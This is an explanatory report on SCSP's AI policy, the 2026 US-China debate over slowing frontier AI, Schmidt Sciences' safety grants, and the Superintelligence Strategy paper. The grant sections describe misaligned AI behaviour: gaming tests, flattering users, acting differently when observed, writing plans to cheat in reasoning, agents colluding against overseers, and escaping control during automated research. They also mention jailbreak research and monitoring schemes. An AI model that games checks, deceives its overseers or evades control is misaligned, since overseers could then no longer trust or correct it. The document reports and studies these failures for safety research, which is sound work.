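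SCSP also compared four ways to staff the authority. Permanent employees would have fewer conflicts of interest but might lose touch with the industry. Fellows on loan from companies would know the latest technology but could return to their employers with details of a competitor's product. The other options were outside contractors and a federally funded research center. SCSP didn't choose a location or a staffing plan, so it was seriously considering a new regulator without committing to one.

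### Elections first

By September, the regulator was a lower priority for SCSP. *Governance of Generative AI* (2023), its memo to the president and Congress, makes five recommendations in order of urgency. The first is to protect elections from AI-generated fakes, the second is to help regulators find the most consequential uses of AI, and the third is to restrict foreign platforms such as TikTok. The fourth is to consider a central AI authority "over time," and the fifth is an international forum on AI risk.

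SCSP still wanted some binding rules. For instance, it thought Congress should require companies to disclose information about their commercial models and training data. But it also wrote that regulation "rightly moves slowly in the United States."

SCSP thought open-source models would increase competition at home but also give adversaries and criminals access to AI. It expected the harms to become clearer as the models improved. But nobody can recall a downloaded model, so the government might learn that one is dangerous only when it's too late to do much about it.

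SCSP warned that without federal legislation on deepfakes in elections, the country risked a "patchwork" of different state laws. Sixteen states had already introduced or passed restrictions on deepfakes. The warning doesn't show what SCSP thinks of state laws on the safety of frontier models.

SCSP says little about loss of control. It briefly mentions "algorithmic misalignment" as a possible new kind of risk, but none of the five recommendations is about it. According to SCSP's companion memo on foreign policy, the international forum was supposed to deal with misuse by criminals and terrorists, harms to society such as biased AI, and the use of AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. An AI system that resists correction doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

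### How the use-case framework works

In November 2023 SCSP and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory published a method for deciding what to regulate. "We cannot, nor should we, regulate every AI use case," Rama Elluru said in SCSP's announcement. SCSP's *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023) has four steps:

1. A regulator decides whether a use of AI could foreseeably do enough harm or good to justify a full assessment.
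2. The regulator scores the harms and the benefits separately, in ten matching pairs of categories such as privacy loss and privacy protection.
3. The regulator uses the scores to decide whether the use is highly consequential. If it is, the regulator for that sector decides whether to encourage, limit or ban it.
4. The regulator checks periodically whether the answer has changed.

Suppose a bank wants to use AI to approve or reject loan applications. SCSP's list of harms includes credit discrimination, where people can't get loans for reasons unrelated to their finances. A regulator can rate this harm from 1 to 5 on four factors for severity and four for likelihood. It adds up the severity ratings and divides by 20, the maximum, then does the same for likelihood and multiplies the two results.

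The table shows this calculation with invented ratings. The last column applies the same method to loss of control, which isn't one of SCSP's listed harms.

| Factor | Credit discrimination | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Scale (how badly it hurts people) | 4 | 5 |
| Scope (how widely it spreads) | 3 | 5 |
| Disproportionality (whether some groups suffer more) | 5 | 1 |
| Duration | 4 | 5 |
| **Severity** | **0.80** | **0.80** |
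| Probability | 4 | 1 |
| Frequency | 4 | 1 |
| Difficulty of catching it in time | 4 | 5 |
| Difficulty of opting out | 3 | 5 |
| **Likelihood** | **0.75** | **0.60** |
| **Magnitude** | **0.60** | **0.48** |

With these ratings, biased lending scores as a bigger harm than losing control of AI. One reason is that a disaster affecting everyone equally gets the lowest rating for disproportionality. Another is that the ratings stop at 5, so the worst imaginable catastrophe can score only five times as high for severity as the mildest harm. SCSP cautions that a 4 isn't exactly twice a 2, but a regulator who multiplies the ratings is treating them that way.

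Averaging can also distort the comparison between harms and benefits. SCSP suggests that regulators could average the scores for the harms in each category, and do the same for benefits. It lists four harms under economic loss but only two benefits under economic access. Suppose wider access to credit also scores 0.60, and everything else in both lists scores 0.10. The benefits then average 0.35 and the harms about 0.23, only because the list of benefits is shorter.

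Regulators can avoid this because SCSP lets them change the weights and says a single harm can be enough to make a use of AI highly consequential. A bank regulator would probably give loan decisions that rating anyway, since discrimination in lending is already illegal. SCSP also recommends a public registry of these decisions, with exceptions for national security and justified trade secrets. The registry would at least let people dispute the ratings.

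The method is much less useful for frontier models, because it assesses uses of AI. A developer training a general-purpose model may not know what people will do with it, and a model that escaped its developer's control during testing might not have a use yet. SCSP had suggested that a central authority could handle problems that cut across sectors, but it had put off that recommendation.

### The response to the AI Action Plan

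In a short statement on July 23, 2025, SCSP praised the broad direction of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and listed its own priorities: chips, data centers, defense, talent, data, and getting allies to adopt American AI. SCSP didn't mention risk, model testing, state laws or open-weight models there.

The administration had addressed at least two of these in the plan. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead tests of whether frontier models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, or might behave unpredictably. SCSP could have praised this, since the Commission had called in 2021 for much better testing.

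The plan's approach to state laws was more controversial. The administration wanted to withhold federal AI funding from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but said it wouldn't interfere with "prudent" ones. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* describes this as milder than Senator Ted Cruz's failed attempt at a moratorium, and points out that people will disagree about which regulations are burdensome. SCSP's 2023 worry about a patchwork suggests some sympathy with the administration, though SCSP had wanted Congress to replace the patchwork with a federal law.

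SCSP's emphasis had clearly changed, though the omissions don't prove that it had changed its mind, because a press release leaves out a lot. In 2023 SCSP used "guardrails" to mean regulations that shape how people develop and use AI, but in *Winning the AI Race*, its newsletter about the plan, the "guardrails" are measures to keep adversaries' technology out of the American supply chain.

One likely reason is that the federal government's priorities had changed too. The Biden administration was negotiating safety commitments with AI companies when SCSP wrote its 2023 papers, and an organization that wants officials to take its advice has reason to write about what they're working on. SCSP's view of open-weight models also seems to have become more favorable. Its October 2026 report on the spread of AI is titled *The Open Frontier*, which suggests that it now sees openness partly as a way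 for America to win, though a title is weak evidence.

### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said that AI development was moving too fast and called for "pacing" the frontier, according to *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026). AI agents had recently caused a series of security incidents, including a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. One way to do this would be to cap the computing power that companies use for research.

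Amodei didn't want to give up the American lead. He also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down too, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Republican leaders rejected the idea. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable but thought it important to stay ahead. Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only help China. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering."

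Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. The White House said they agreed to create a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. They did not agree to slow anything down. Before the talks, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," and afterward he said he still intended to outpace China.

### SCSP's account of the Chinese debate

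SCSP published *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) on September 29, four days after the summit. Lee, SCSP's director for global partnerships, tries to explain why Trump and Beijing both opposed restraint and then agreed to manage risks together.

Lee answers that the two countries are having different debates. Americans are debating safety and speed, particularly how fast companies should improve frontier models when nobody can fully test or secure them. The debate in China is mainly about control and speed, because officials want people and companies to adopt AI quickly but worry that it will weaken the Communist Party's hold on information and social order.

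Lee's main evidence is an essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, who identified six kinds of AI risk. He started with political security, warning that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He wanted stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and better monitoring, and did not suggest slowing down.

Lee also divides the Chinese government roughly along these lines, with the security ministry and the internet regulator favoring control, and the planning agency and the industry ministry favoring speed. The latter two are carrying out a plan for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Some Chinese researchers and officials worry about losing control of AI, and the internet regulator's latest risk framework includes this risk. But Lee thinks these researchers and officials have much less power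 than the security and industrial agencies.

Lee's account explains Beijing's behavior fairly well. A channel for reporting incidents gives the government more information and doesn't slow adoption, while pacing would limit research without doing anything about fake videos of party leaders. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) provides outside support for this account. In it, the imagined Chinese response to a rogue AI is to shut it off, black out the internet and round up whoever was responsible. That might work on a system in one data center, but not on copies already running abroad.

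The evidence from Chen Yixin's essay is weaker than it looks. A minister of state security could be expected to put political security first, whatever his colleagues thought. The division between agencies is also untidy, as Lee acknowledges. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July Chinese authorities were building a safety benchmark for AI models, in work linked to the industry ministry. But the risks it covers include data leaks and hallucinations, so it doesn't contradict Lee's view that loss of control is a secondary issue.

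The contrast oversimplifies the American side. Johnson and Bessent both stressed staying ahead of China, and SCSP, without mentioning safety, welcomed the Action Plan as a step toward winning a "techno-economic competition."

Loss of control is far more prominent in Lee's article than in SCSP's 2023 papers. But Lee brings it up to describe what Americans and Chinese worry about, so the article is better evidence that SCSP follows the subject than that it wants the government to act on it.

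It is unclear whether SCSP supports slowing down. Lee's account makes a joint slowdown look unlikely, but someone could accept all of it and still want American companies to slow down on their own. SCSP's other positions suggest it would oppose that, because it thinks the contest with China will be decided by 2030 and so has a strong reason not to lose time. Schmidt has made a separate proposal about superintelligence and deterrence, but his views aren't necessarily SCSP's.

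### Whether China would agree to slow down

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears people argue that America needs to slow down before AI escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. He noticed that many of them admit they aren't experts on China. Lee's article supports the claim that China won't slow down, at least for now. Other analysts question whether that will last, or whether it matters.

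Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that China could come to take AI safety seriously, as it did climate change, if its policymakers see safety as a domestic priority and not a foreign demand. In his account, they reached a turning point on climate in the late 2000s and now believe that climate change is real and that their country should help stop it. One weakness of the comparison is that China could build huge industries in solar panels and electric cars while cutting emissions, whereas slowing AI research doesn't offer anything similar to sell.

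In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Lim (2026) also sees room for agreement, provided Beijing gets an equal say in setting standards. If that's right, Amodei made his proposal harder for China to accept by combining it with tighter chip controls.

Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down even if China doesn't. The American lead in models is only a few months, but Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, an advantage that would take years to lose. American companies could use some of that computing power to deploy AI widely while holding back research. This argument depends on the ninefold estimate. The advantage looks smaller going by Sullivan's figure for China's effective share of chips, although he was measuring something different. Parrack also assumes that slowing down would make AI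 safer.

The Chinese commentators in Qi's article see the whole American debate as an attempt to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that companies call for a slowdown when "it gets harder to stay ahead" and that none of them will slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety warnings a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming lead.

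Amodei's request for tighter chip controls partly supports their theory. But they also interpret the opposite position, that America must not slow down, as containment. If both positions count as containment, nothing an American says about the speed of AI could be evidence against their theory. The theory also doesn't explain why the companies with the best models would ask for limits on their own research, unless Ma is right that the companies don't mean it.

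### What became of the dialogue

The White House said the superintelligence dialogue would next meet by November, but it is unclear whether it did. Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. That would go further than the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons, but China's short official record of the meeting adds little detail.

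Three days before the meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The warning may reflect only the journal's view, and it didn't include a call for a slowdown. Still, it suggests that the fear of losing control of AI has spread beyond the small community Lee described in September, and it gives some support to Chan's idea that Chinese leaders could adopt that fear.

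The two governments would also have to agree on what their incident channel is for. American officials use "superintelligence" loosely, so an "SI incident" could mean a model breaking out of its developer's computers, which is closer to Amodei's worry, or a fake video of Xi, which is closer to Chen Yixin's.

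## How Schmidt Sciences funds AI safety research

A channel for reporting AI incidents is only useful if somebody can tell when a model has gone wrong. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024) states that "so far, no clear way has emerged" to know whether a large language model is safe. Schmidt Sciences has since paid academics to look for one through grants for AI safety science. It also runs AI2050, an older fellowship program that supports some safety research along with much else.

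### AI2050

Eric and Wendy Schmidt started AI2050 in early 2022 and pledged $125 million to it over five years, according to Schmidt Futures, which ran the program at first. Eric Schmidt chairs it with James Manyika, now a senior vice president at Google. The idea came partly from *The Age of AI*, a book Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Dan Huttenlocher. In the launch announcement, Schmidt Futures linked AI2050 to SCSP, calling AI2050 the latest in a series of the couple's efforts to support AI research and SCSP an earlier example.

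Fellows start by imagining that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, then ask which problems people solved along the way. Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* gives ten. Two are plainly about safety. One covers the faults of AI systems in use, such as bias, errors and weak security, and the other is keeping control of increasingly powerful AI. The eighth is competition and cooperation between countries and companies. Manyika's examples include verifiable AI treaties and avoiding races "at the expense of safety."

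AI2050's first problem, though, is to overcome the scientific limits that keep AI from becoming more powerful, up to and including AGI. The program aimed from the start to make AI more capable as well as safer.

Schmidt Sciences says it chooses fellows through closed nominations, so researchers cannot apply, and requires fellows to publish their work and make it open source. Closed nominations save researchers from writing proposals that would mostly fail, but they favor people the nominators already know.

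The table shows the size of each cohort. The names of the first 99 fellows come from Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*. The funding figures come from Schmidt Sciences' announcements for 2024, the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researcher awarded Schmidt Sciences fellowship to ensure AI benefits society* for 2025, and Kohlhaas (2026), *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*. The $300,000 figure comes from a Schmidt Futures notice that dates the cohort to 2024, but its number of fellows matches the 2023 cohort.

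| Cohort | Senior fellows | Early-career fellows | Announced funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | Unclear |
| 2023 | 7 | 19 | Up to $300,000 for each early-career fellow |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | Up to $12 million in total |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | $18 million in total |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | Up to $16 million in total |

That makes 127 fellows, and up to $46 million for the last three cohorts. To reach the pledged $125 million, the first two cohorts would have had to receive about $79 million, which isn't plausible. Even if all 34 of their early-career fellows got $300,000, about $10 million in total, the 12 senior fellows would have had to get nearly $6 million each, while the entire 2024 cohort shared $12 million. So the fellowships have almost certainly cost far less than the pledge. Extra grants for collaboration and computing may make up some of the difference, and the five years aren't quite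 over.

### How much of AI2050 is about safety

Many AI2050 projects mix safety with other aims, so any estimate of the safety share is rough. Of the five senior fellows named in 2024, only Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto had a project directly about the safety of very capable systems. He wanted to put an upper limit on the probability of rare bad behavior that might never appear in testing. Two others worked on building human values into AI and on cooperation between AI agents, which are at least related to safety. The remaining two studied jobs and scientific discovery.

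Safety looks more prominent in 2026. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reports that two fellows are working on safety projects, with Francis Bach auditing AI systems' actions against explicit safety rules and Sahar Abdelnabi studying when AI agents should trust each other. A third fellow, Maksym Andriushchenko, is studying how to measure AI's capabilities and risks. Kohlhaas reports that at Carnegie Mellon, Andrea Bajcsy is working on robots that predict the consequences of their actions and ask for help, and Daniel Fried is working on ways for AI agents to verify each other's commitments.

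But the same cohort includes Akari Asai, who is building agents for scientific research, and Bernhard Schölkopf, who works on models that learn cause and effect by experimenting. Chris Maddison is working on a shortage of data in drug discovery, according to the University of Toronto's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*. Five of these eight projects are mainly about safety or reliability, but the eight aren't a random sample of the 28, and universities may like to advertise safety work.

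A reasonable guess is that between a fifth and a half of AI2050's funding goes to safety. If that's right, the program has committed roughly $9 million to $23 million to safety since 2024, about as much as the first round of the dedicated safety program or more. The rest goes to projects such as faster scientific computing and the design of new materials, which are described in MIT News' *MIT affiliates named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*. Schmidt's comment on the 2025 cohort fit these projects. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin researchers win Schmidt Sciences AI2050 fellowships* quotes him as saying that "AI is underhyped, especially when it comes to its potential to benefit humanity."

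Several AI2050 fellows run or founded safety organizations. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Adam Gleave leads the research group FAR.AI, and Jacob Steinhardt started Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems. It is hard to know how much credit AI2050 deserves for their work, because it picks people who are already doing well, and many of them would have found money elsewhere.

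### Twenty-seven projects, mostly about testing

Schmidt Sciences announced the first round of AI Safety Science in February 2025. The program began from a criticism of benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. In its 2024 agenda, Schmidt Sciences wrote that safety benchmarks rarely had a clear scientific basis and that new models quickly outgrew them. It wanted general principles for building tests, so that researchers wouldn't have to start again with every generation of models.

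Besides funding, grant recipients received computing power from the Center for AI Safety and API access to OpenAI's models, according to Schmidt Sciences.

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists the titles of all 27 projects. Twelve titles mention agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Funding work on agents showed foresight in early 2025, when few people used them for serious work. At least two projects are about contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data and the model scores well from memory. Another, on a "Cautious Scientist AI," is probably Yoshua Bengio's, because he uses the name "Scientist AI" for his proposal to build systems that explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

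Three of the projects give a fair idea of the range.

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out to measure how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). A developer needs to know this before deciding whether to release a model. But it is hard to infer the level of danger from a test score, because an agent that succeeds against a practice target might fail against a company with alert defenders, and one that fails might succeed a month later with better tools.

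Bo Li, also at Illinois, planned a virtual environment that automatically attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. She is also asking how much access to a model different kinds of testing require. Outside testers can often only type in prompts and read the answers. If that is enough, a government could test a model without seeing how the company built it, but if testers have to look inside the model, they need the company's cooperation or a law that compels it.

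In a new project, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon is studying why an attack developed against one model often works on others. In 2023 he and his colleagues showed how to get around the safety guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. If models share weaknesses because they learn from similar data, a company can't protect its model just by keeping it secret, since attackers can develop their attacks on an open-weight model.

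The universities published these descriptions of planned work as the grants began. What the research has found is much harder to determine, because Schmidt Sciences lists the projects by title without results, and an outsider has to trace each one to its papers. Even good papers would only partly show whether the program worked. Its stated aim was "concrete, implementable" methods, so it will have succeeded if developers or government testers use them.

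### A second round, on models that reason

Schmidt Sciences next funded 20 projects on inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they usually do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer. Safety researchers can also read this reasoning, where a model that is planning to cheat may write down its plan.

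Reading a model's written reasoning only helps if it reflects what the model is really doing, and often it doesn't. Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon received a grant to make this reasoning more faithful, according to Stanford MS&E's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington is studying motivated reasoning, in which a person, or perhaps a model, settles on a conclusion first and finds the arguments afterward. Another project in the round is about Hawthorne effects, changes in behavior caused by being watched.

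A model's written reasoning can also reveal dangerous information that the model refuses to give in its answer. Sijia Liu of Michigan State University leads a project, with Atlas Wang of the University of Texas, on removing such knowledge from both the reasoning and the answer, according to UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*.

Caliskan's grant was $300,000, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). If the other 19 were about the same size, the round cost around $6 million. By then the universities called the awards "Science of Trustworthy AI" grants, and Schmidt Sciences now lists both rounds under that name.

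### The 2026 call

The 2026 call offered much larger grants of up to $1 million in the lower tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the upper tier, over one to three years, according to Schmidt Sciences. A $5 million award would be more than 13 times the average in the first round. Applicants could also ask for time on Schmidt Sciences' own advanced chips, help from software engineers, and credits for companies' frontier models.

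Schmidt Sciences' staff and outside reviewers judged the proposals on scientific quality, cost, the team's expertise, and whether there was a "plausible argument" that success would reduce risks from frontier AI. They preferred collaborations between several labs. For the upper tier, they gave priority to projects that would be the lead researcher's main focus, which should discourage well-known professors from adding their names to their students' work.

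The call also lists common reasons why proposals fail, including offering a new test without a credible argument that it measures what it is supposed to, and promising to "explore" a subject without naming any experiments. Applicants also had to explain what people would learn if the project didn't work. These demands are sensible, and the first suggests that Schmidt Sciences was wary of funding more new benchmarks.

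Applications were due on May 17, and Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants of its decisions in the summer. The program's page of funded projects lists those from the first round and the reasoning round, but none from the 2026 call. It is therefore unclear who won, and whether Schmidt Sciences made several multimillion-dollar awards or mostly stayed with smaller ones.

Schmidt Sciences also ran an interpretability pilot that spring, which offered $300,000 to $1 million for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behavior, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

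### Aim one: why models learn the wrong goals

*The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out Schmidt Sciences' three research aims. It compares frontier AI development to alchemy because developers add data and computing power, train for longer and hope that good behavior emerges.

The first aim is to characterize and forecast misalignment. Schmidt Sciences defines a model's "goal" as whatever the model reliably steers toward in practice, whether or not it has anything like a plan inside it.

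A model can end up with the wrong goal in two main ways. The first is misspecification, when developers reward something other than what they want. For example, a company that trains a customer service model to earn high ratings may get one that flatters customers. The second is underspecification, which is harder to notice because the reward fits more than one goal. A coding model that can't edit its tests during training earns the same reward whether it has learned to fix bugs or to make tests pass, and the difference shows up only when somebody lets it edit the tests.

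Schmidt Sciences also wants researchers to predict such failures. They might find, for example, that they can use some measurable trait of a small model to predict how a larger one will misbehave. Prediction is much harder if risks appear suddenly rather than grow gradually as models improve, because researchers could then learn little about next year's models by testing this year's.

### Aim two: tests that hold up and fixes that last

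The second aim covers both measuring safety and improving it. Schmidt Sciences borrows two ideas from psychology for judging a test. Construct validity means the test measures what it claims to, such as honesty and not just politeness. Predictive validity means the results match how the model behaves in real use. A good test should also keep working after developers start training their models to pass it.

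Rare failures are particularly hard to rule out by testing. If a model fails with probability p on each task, its chance of getting through n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 10,000 tests without a failure, a researcher can be 95% confident only that the model fails less than about once in 3,300 tasks. One first-round project, "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents," is named for 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000 tasks. Showing that by testing alone would take about 300,000 tasks in a row without a failure, and a popular model may handle that many requests in minutes.

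The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. They may not, especially if the model can detect tests. In that case, more tests of the same kind only measure more precisely how the model behaves in tests. This is why researchers like Grosse look for ways to estimate the risk of rare failures without waiting to see one.

Schmidt Sciences wants methods for improving models that change what a model learns. It thinks most current methods change only what a model says. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model may learn to refuse only requests that resemble those in its training. Good behavior in situations quite unlike the training would be evidence of a real improvement.

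### Aim three: supervising systems that know more than people

The first two aims mostly assume that a person can recognize bad work. The third covers cases where nobody can, because the model is better at the task than its supervisors.

Sometimes this isn't a serious problem, since checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A mathematician may be able to check a proof she could never have written. A long-term investment plan, or a large program with a carefully hidden flaw, is much harder to check.

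Researchers have proposed several ways for weaker supervisors to oversee stronger models. A supervisor can break a hard task into pieces that a person can check, have two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, or use a weaker but more trusted model to watch the stronger one. Each method could fail. For example, two AI judges trained on the same data may make the same mistake and agree with each other. Most of the work on these methods has been theoretical, and Schmidt Sciences wants experiments that show when the methods fail.

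It distinguishes supervision during training, which shapes what a model learns, from supervision during use, which has to limit what the model can do regardless of what it has learned. Of all the research here, the work on supervision during use comes closest to preventing loss of control.

The third aim also covers groups of AI agents. Even if every agent in a group passes its tests, the group may do something none of them would have done alone. Agents could learn to cooperate against their overseers, or one agent's error could spread to the rest.

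### The Alignment Project and Yoshua Bengio

In July 2025, Schmidt Sciences also joined the Alignment Project, a coalition led by the UK's AI Security Institute that planned to spend up to $20 million on research, with up to $1.3 million per project. Other members included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025). The coalition also planned to offer computing power and to seek venture capital for companies that make safety tools.

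The $20 million is the goal for the whole coalition, and Schmidt Sciences didn't disclose its own share.

The project's advisory board included Kolter and Bengio, both of whom had received money from Schmidt Sciences for safety research. The other two members were the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln. Having grantees as advisers means that a small group helps decide what counts as a promising idea. This isn't necessarily improper, since few people are qualified to advise on such research and most of them need grants.

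Schmidt Sciences said in the same announcement that it had supported Bengio's safety research, but it didn't give an amount or make clear whether the support went beyond his first-round grant. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer kinds of AI.

### Whether researchers in China can apply

The 2026 call mentions neither China nor American leadership. It was "open globally" to universities, national laboratories and nonprofit research groups, apparently including those in China, and Schmidt Sciences encouraged collaboration across borders. American sanctions and export rules might still make it hard to pay certain Chinese institutions or give them time on advanced chips.

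The interpretability pilot was also open globally. AI2050 makes awards "across the globe," but its first 99 fellows worked in only eight countries, including India, Singapore and South Africa, and none of their listed institutions is in China. Because AI2050 doesn't take applications, it's impossible to tell whether Schmidt Sciences avoided Chinese researchers or nobody nominated them.

Chinese developers can use much of the research Schmidt Sciences funds, because AI2050 fellows have to publish. Schmidt Sciences describes basic research on trustworthy AI as "a global public good" that companies have too little reason to fund.

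Schmidt Sciences may begin supporting research that bears directly on relations between countries. Its *AI Institute Fellow in Residence*, a job advertisement reposted on a recruiting site, includes "hardware-enabled verification of AI agreements" among four research areas. This kind of verification would use features of the chips themselves to check whether a country or company is keeping a promise, such as a limit on the size of its training runs. The Commission opposed a ban on autonomous weapons partly because nobody could verify it. Schmidt Sciences planned to hire at most four of these fellows in 2026, and they might all choose other subjects, so the advertisement indicates interest in verification but does not establish a program.

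### Size and choice of topics

When Schmidt Sciences announced the first round, it wrote that funding for safety research "falls far short of what's needed," and Michael Belinsky, who led the program, blamed philanthropy as well as companies and governments. Schmidt had written in The Wall Street Journal a year earlier that many large language models cost more than $100 million to develop. The 27 projects together cost about a tenth of that, and about 3% of what the Schmidt Fund disbursed in 2024.

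One good reply is that testing a model costs much less than building one. Another is that when nobody knows which methods will work, it makes sense to try many cheaply and then give more to the best, which is roughly what Schmidt Sciences seems to be doing with its larger awards. But this takes time. More than a year passed between the first grants and the deadline for the 2026 call, and the models changed a great deal meanwhile.

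The call also limits overhead, the share of a grant that pays for things like buildings and administration, to 10%. American universities often charge the federal government several times that rate. With the limit, more of Schmidt's money pays for research, but universities have to cover the rest of the overhead themselves, and poorer institutions may not be able to.

The 2026 call is only for technical work, and a more basic question is whether that is the right thing to fund. Even a perfect test is no use if a company can ignore the result. AI2050 does cover governance, at least on Manyika's list, and its fellows include Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies China's AI industry. Schmidt Sciences could also answer that regulators can't enforce safety standards without reliable tests.

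Some of the research will make AI more useful as well as safer. An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks is a much better product than one that fails once in a hundred, and companies would give it more to do. Schmidt Sciences is open about this and says it wants to enable "trustworthy deployment." That is fine if the research makes the systems trustworthy. If it only fixes the small, visible mistakes, people may rely on the systems more while the rarer, more serious failures remain.

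The program also depends on the companies whose models it studies. OpenAI provided access for the first round, and Kolter, one of the grantees, sits on OpenAI's board. A company can withdraw access, and researchers who use a model through a developer interface can't inspect its internal workings. But without the companies' help, academics could hardly study the best closed models. They can inspect open-weight models fully, but few university labs can afford the chips to run one as large as Kimi K3.

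## Schmidt's own proposal for superintelligence and deterrence

Schmidt has also proposed what governments should do if nobody can be sure that the most powerful AI is safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats rivalry between countries and the danger of an AI catastrophe as parts of one problem. Dan Hendrycks is the AI2050 fellow who directs the Center for AI Safety. Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, when the paper came out in March 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). The three men published it under their own names, so it isn't SCSP policy.

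### When AI does the research

*Superintelligence Strategy* warns of threats from rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control. Much of its argument depends on an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. In the paper's example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

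The result could be superintelligence, and whoever controlled it might quickly invent weapons that overpower everyone else's. A way to track nuclear submarines, for example, would leave a rival unable to hit back after a first strike.

It's also possible that nobody would control it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think developers can control today's individual models reasonably well, but that in a full-speed recursion "losing control is highly likely and the default." Each generation of AIs would design the next faster than people could check the work. Checking it properly would slow the machines to human speed, and a country in a race would be reluctant to do that.

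*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. According to the paper, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would set the atmosphere on fire. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

### Keeping AI from terrorists and staying competitive

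The strategy combines deterrence between the major powers, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small rogue states, mainly by treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that identifies the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they were supposed to be. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays and shut down if someone had smuggled it into another country.

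"Superintelligence Strategy" calls on governments to agree to prohibit open-weight releases of models with expert-level virology skills. It also calls for mandatory government tests of developers' safeguards against misuse, a subject SCSP left out of its response to the AI Action Plan. Schmidt and his co-authors hope China will adopt similar controls, since China, like America, does not want terrorists to make a new virus.

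*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that American AI companies have enough security to stop a well-funded terrorist group, but advises against trying to keep out China's best hackers. Keeping them out could take years, and it would mean excluding the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most of these companies.

The competitiveness part of *Superintelligence Strategy* is the most like SCSP's work. The paper recommends that the United States secure its supply of drone parts, ease immigration for AI scientists, and make advanced AI chips at home because it depends on Taiwan for them. Some of the paper's other ideas are less familiar. To keep automation from concentrating power, for example, a government could give every citizen control over a share of the country's computing power, to use or rent out.

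### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

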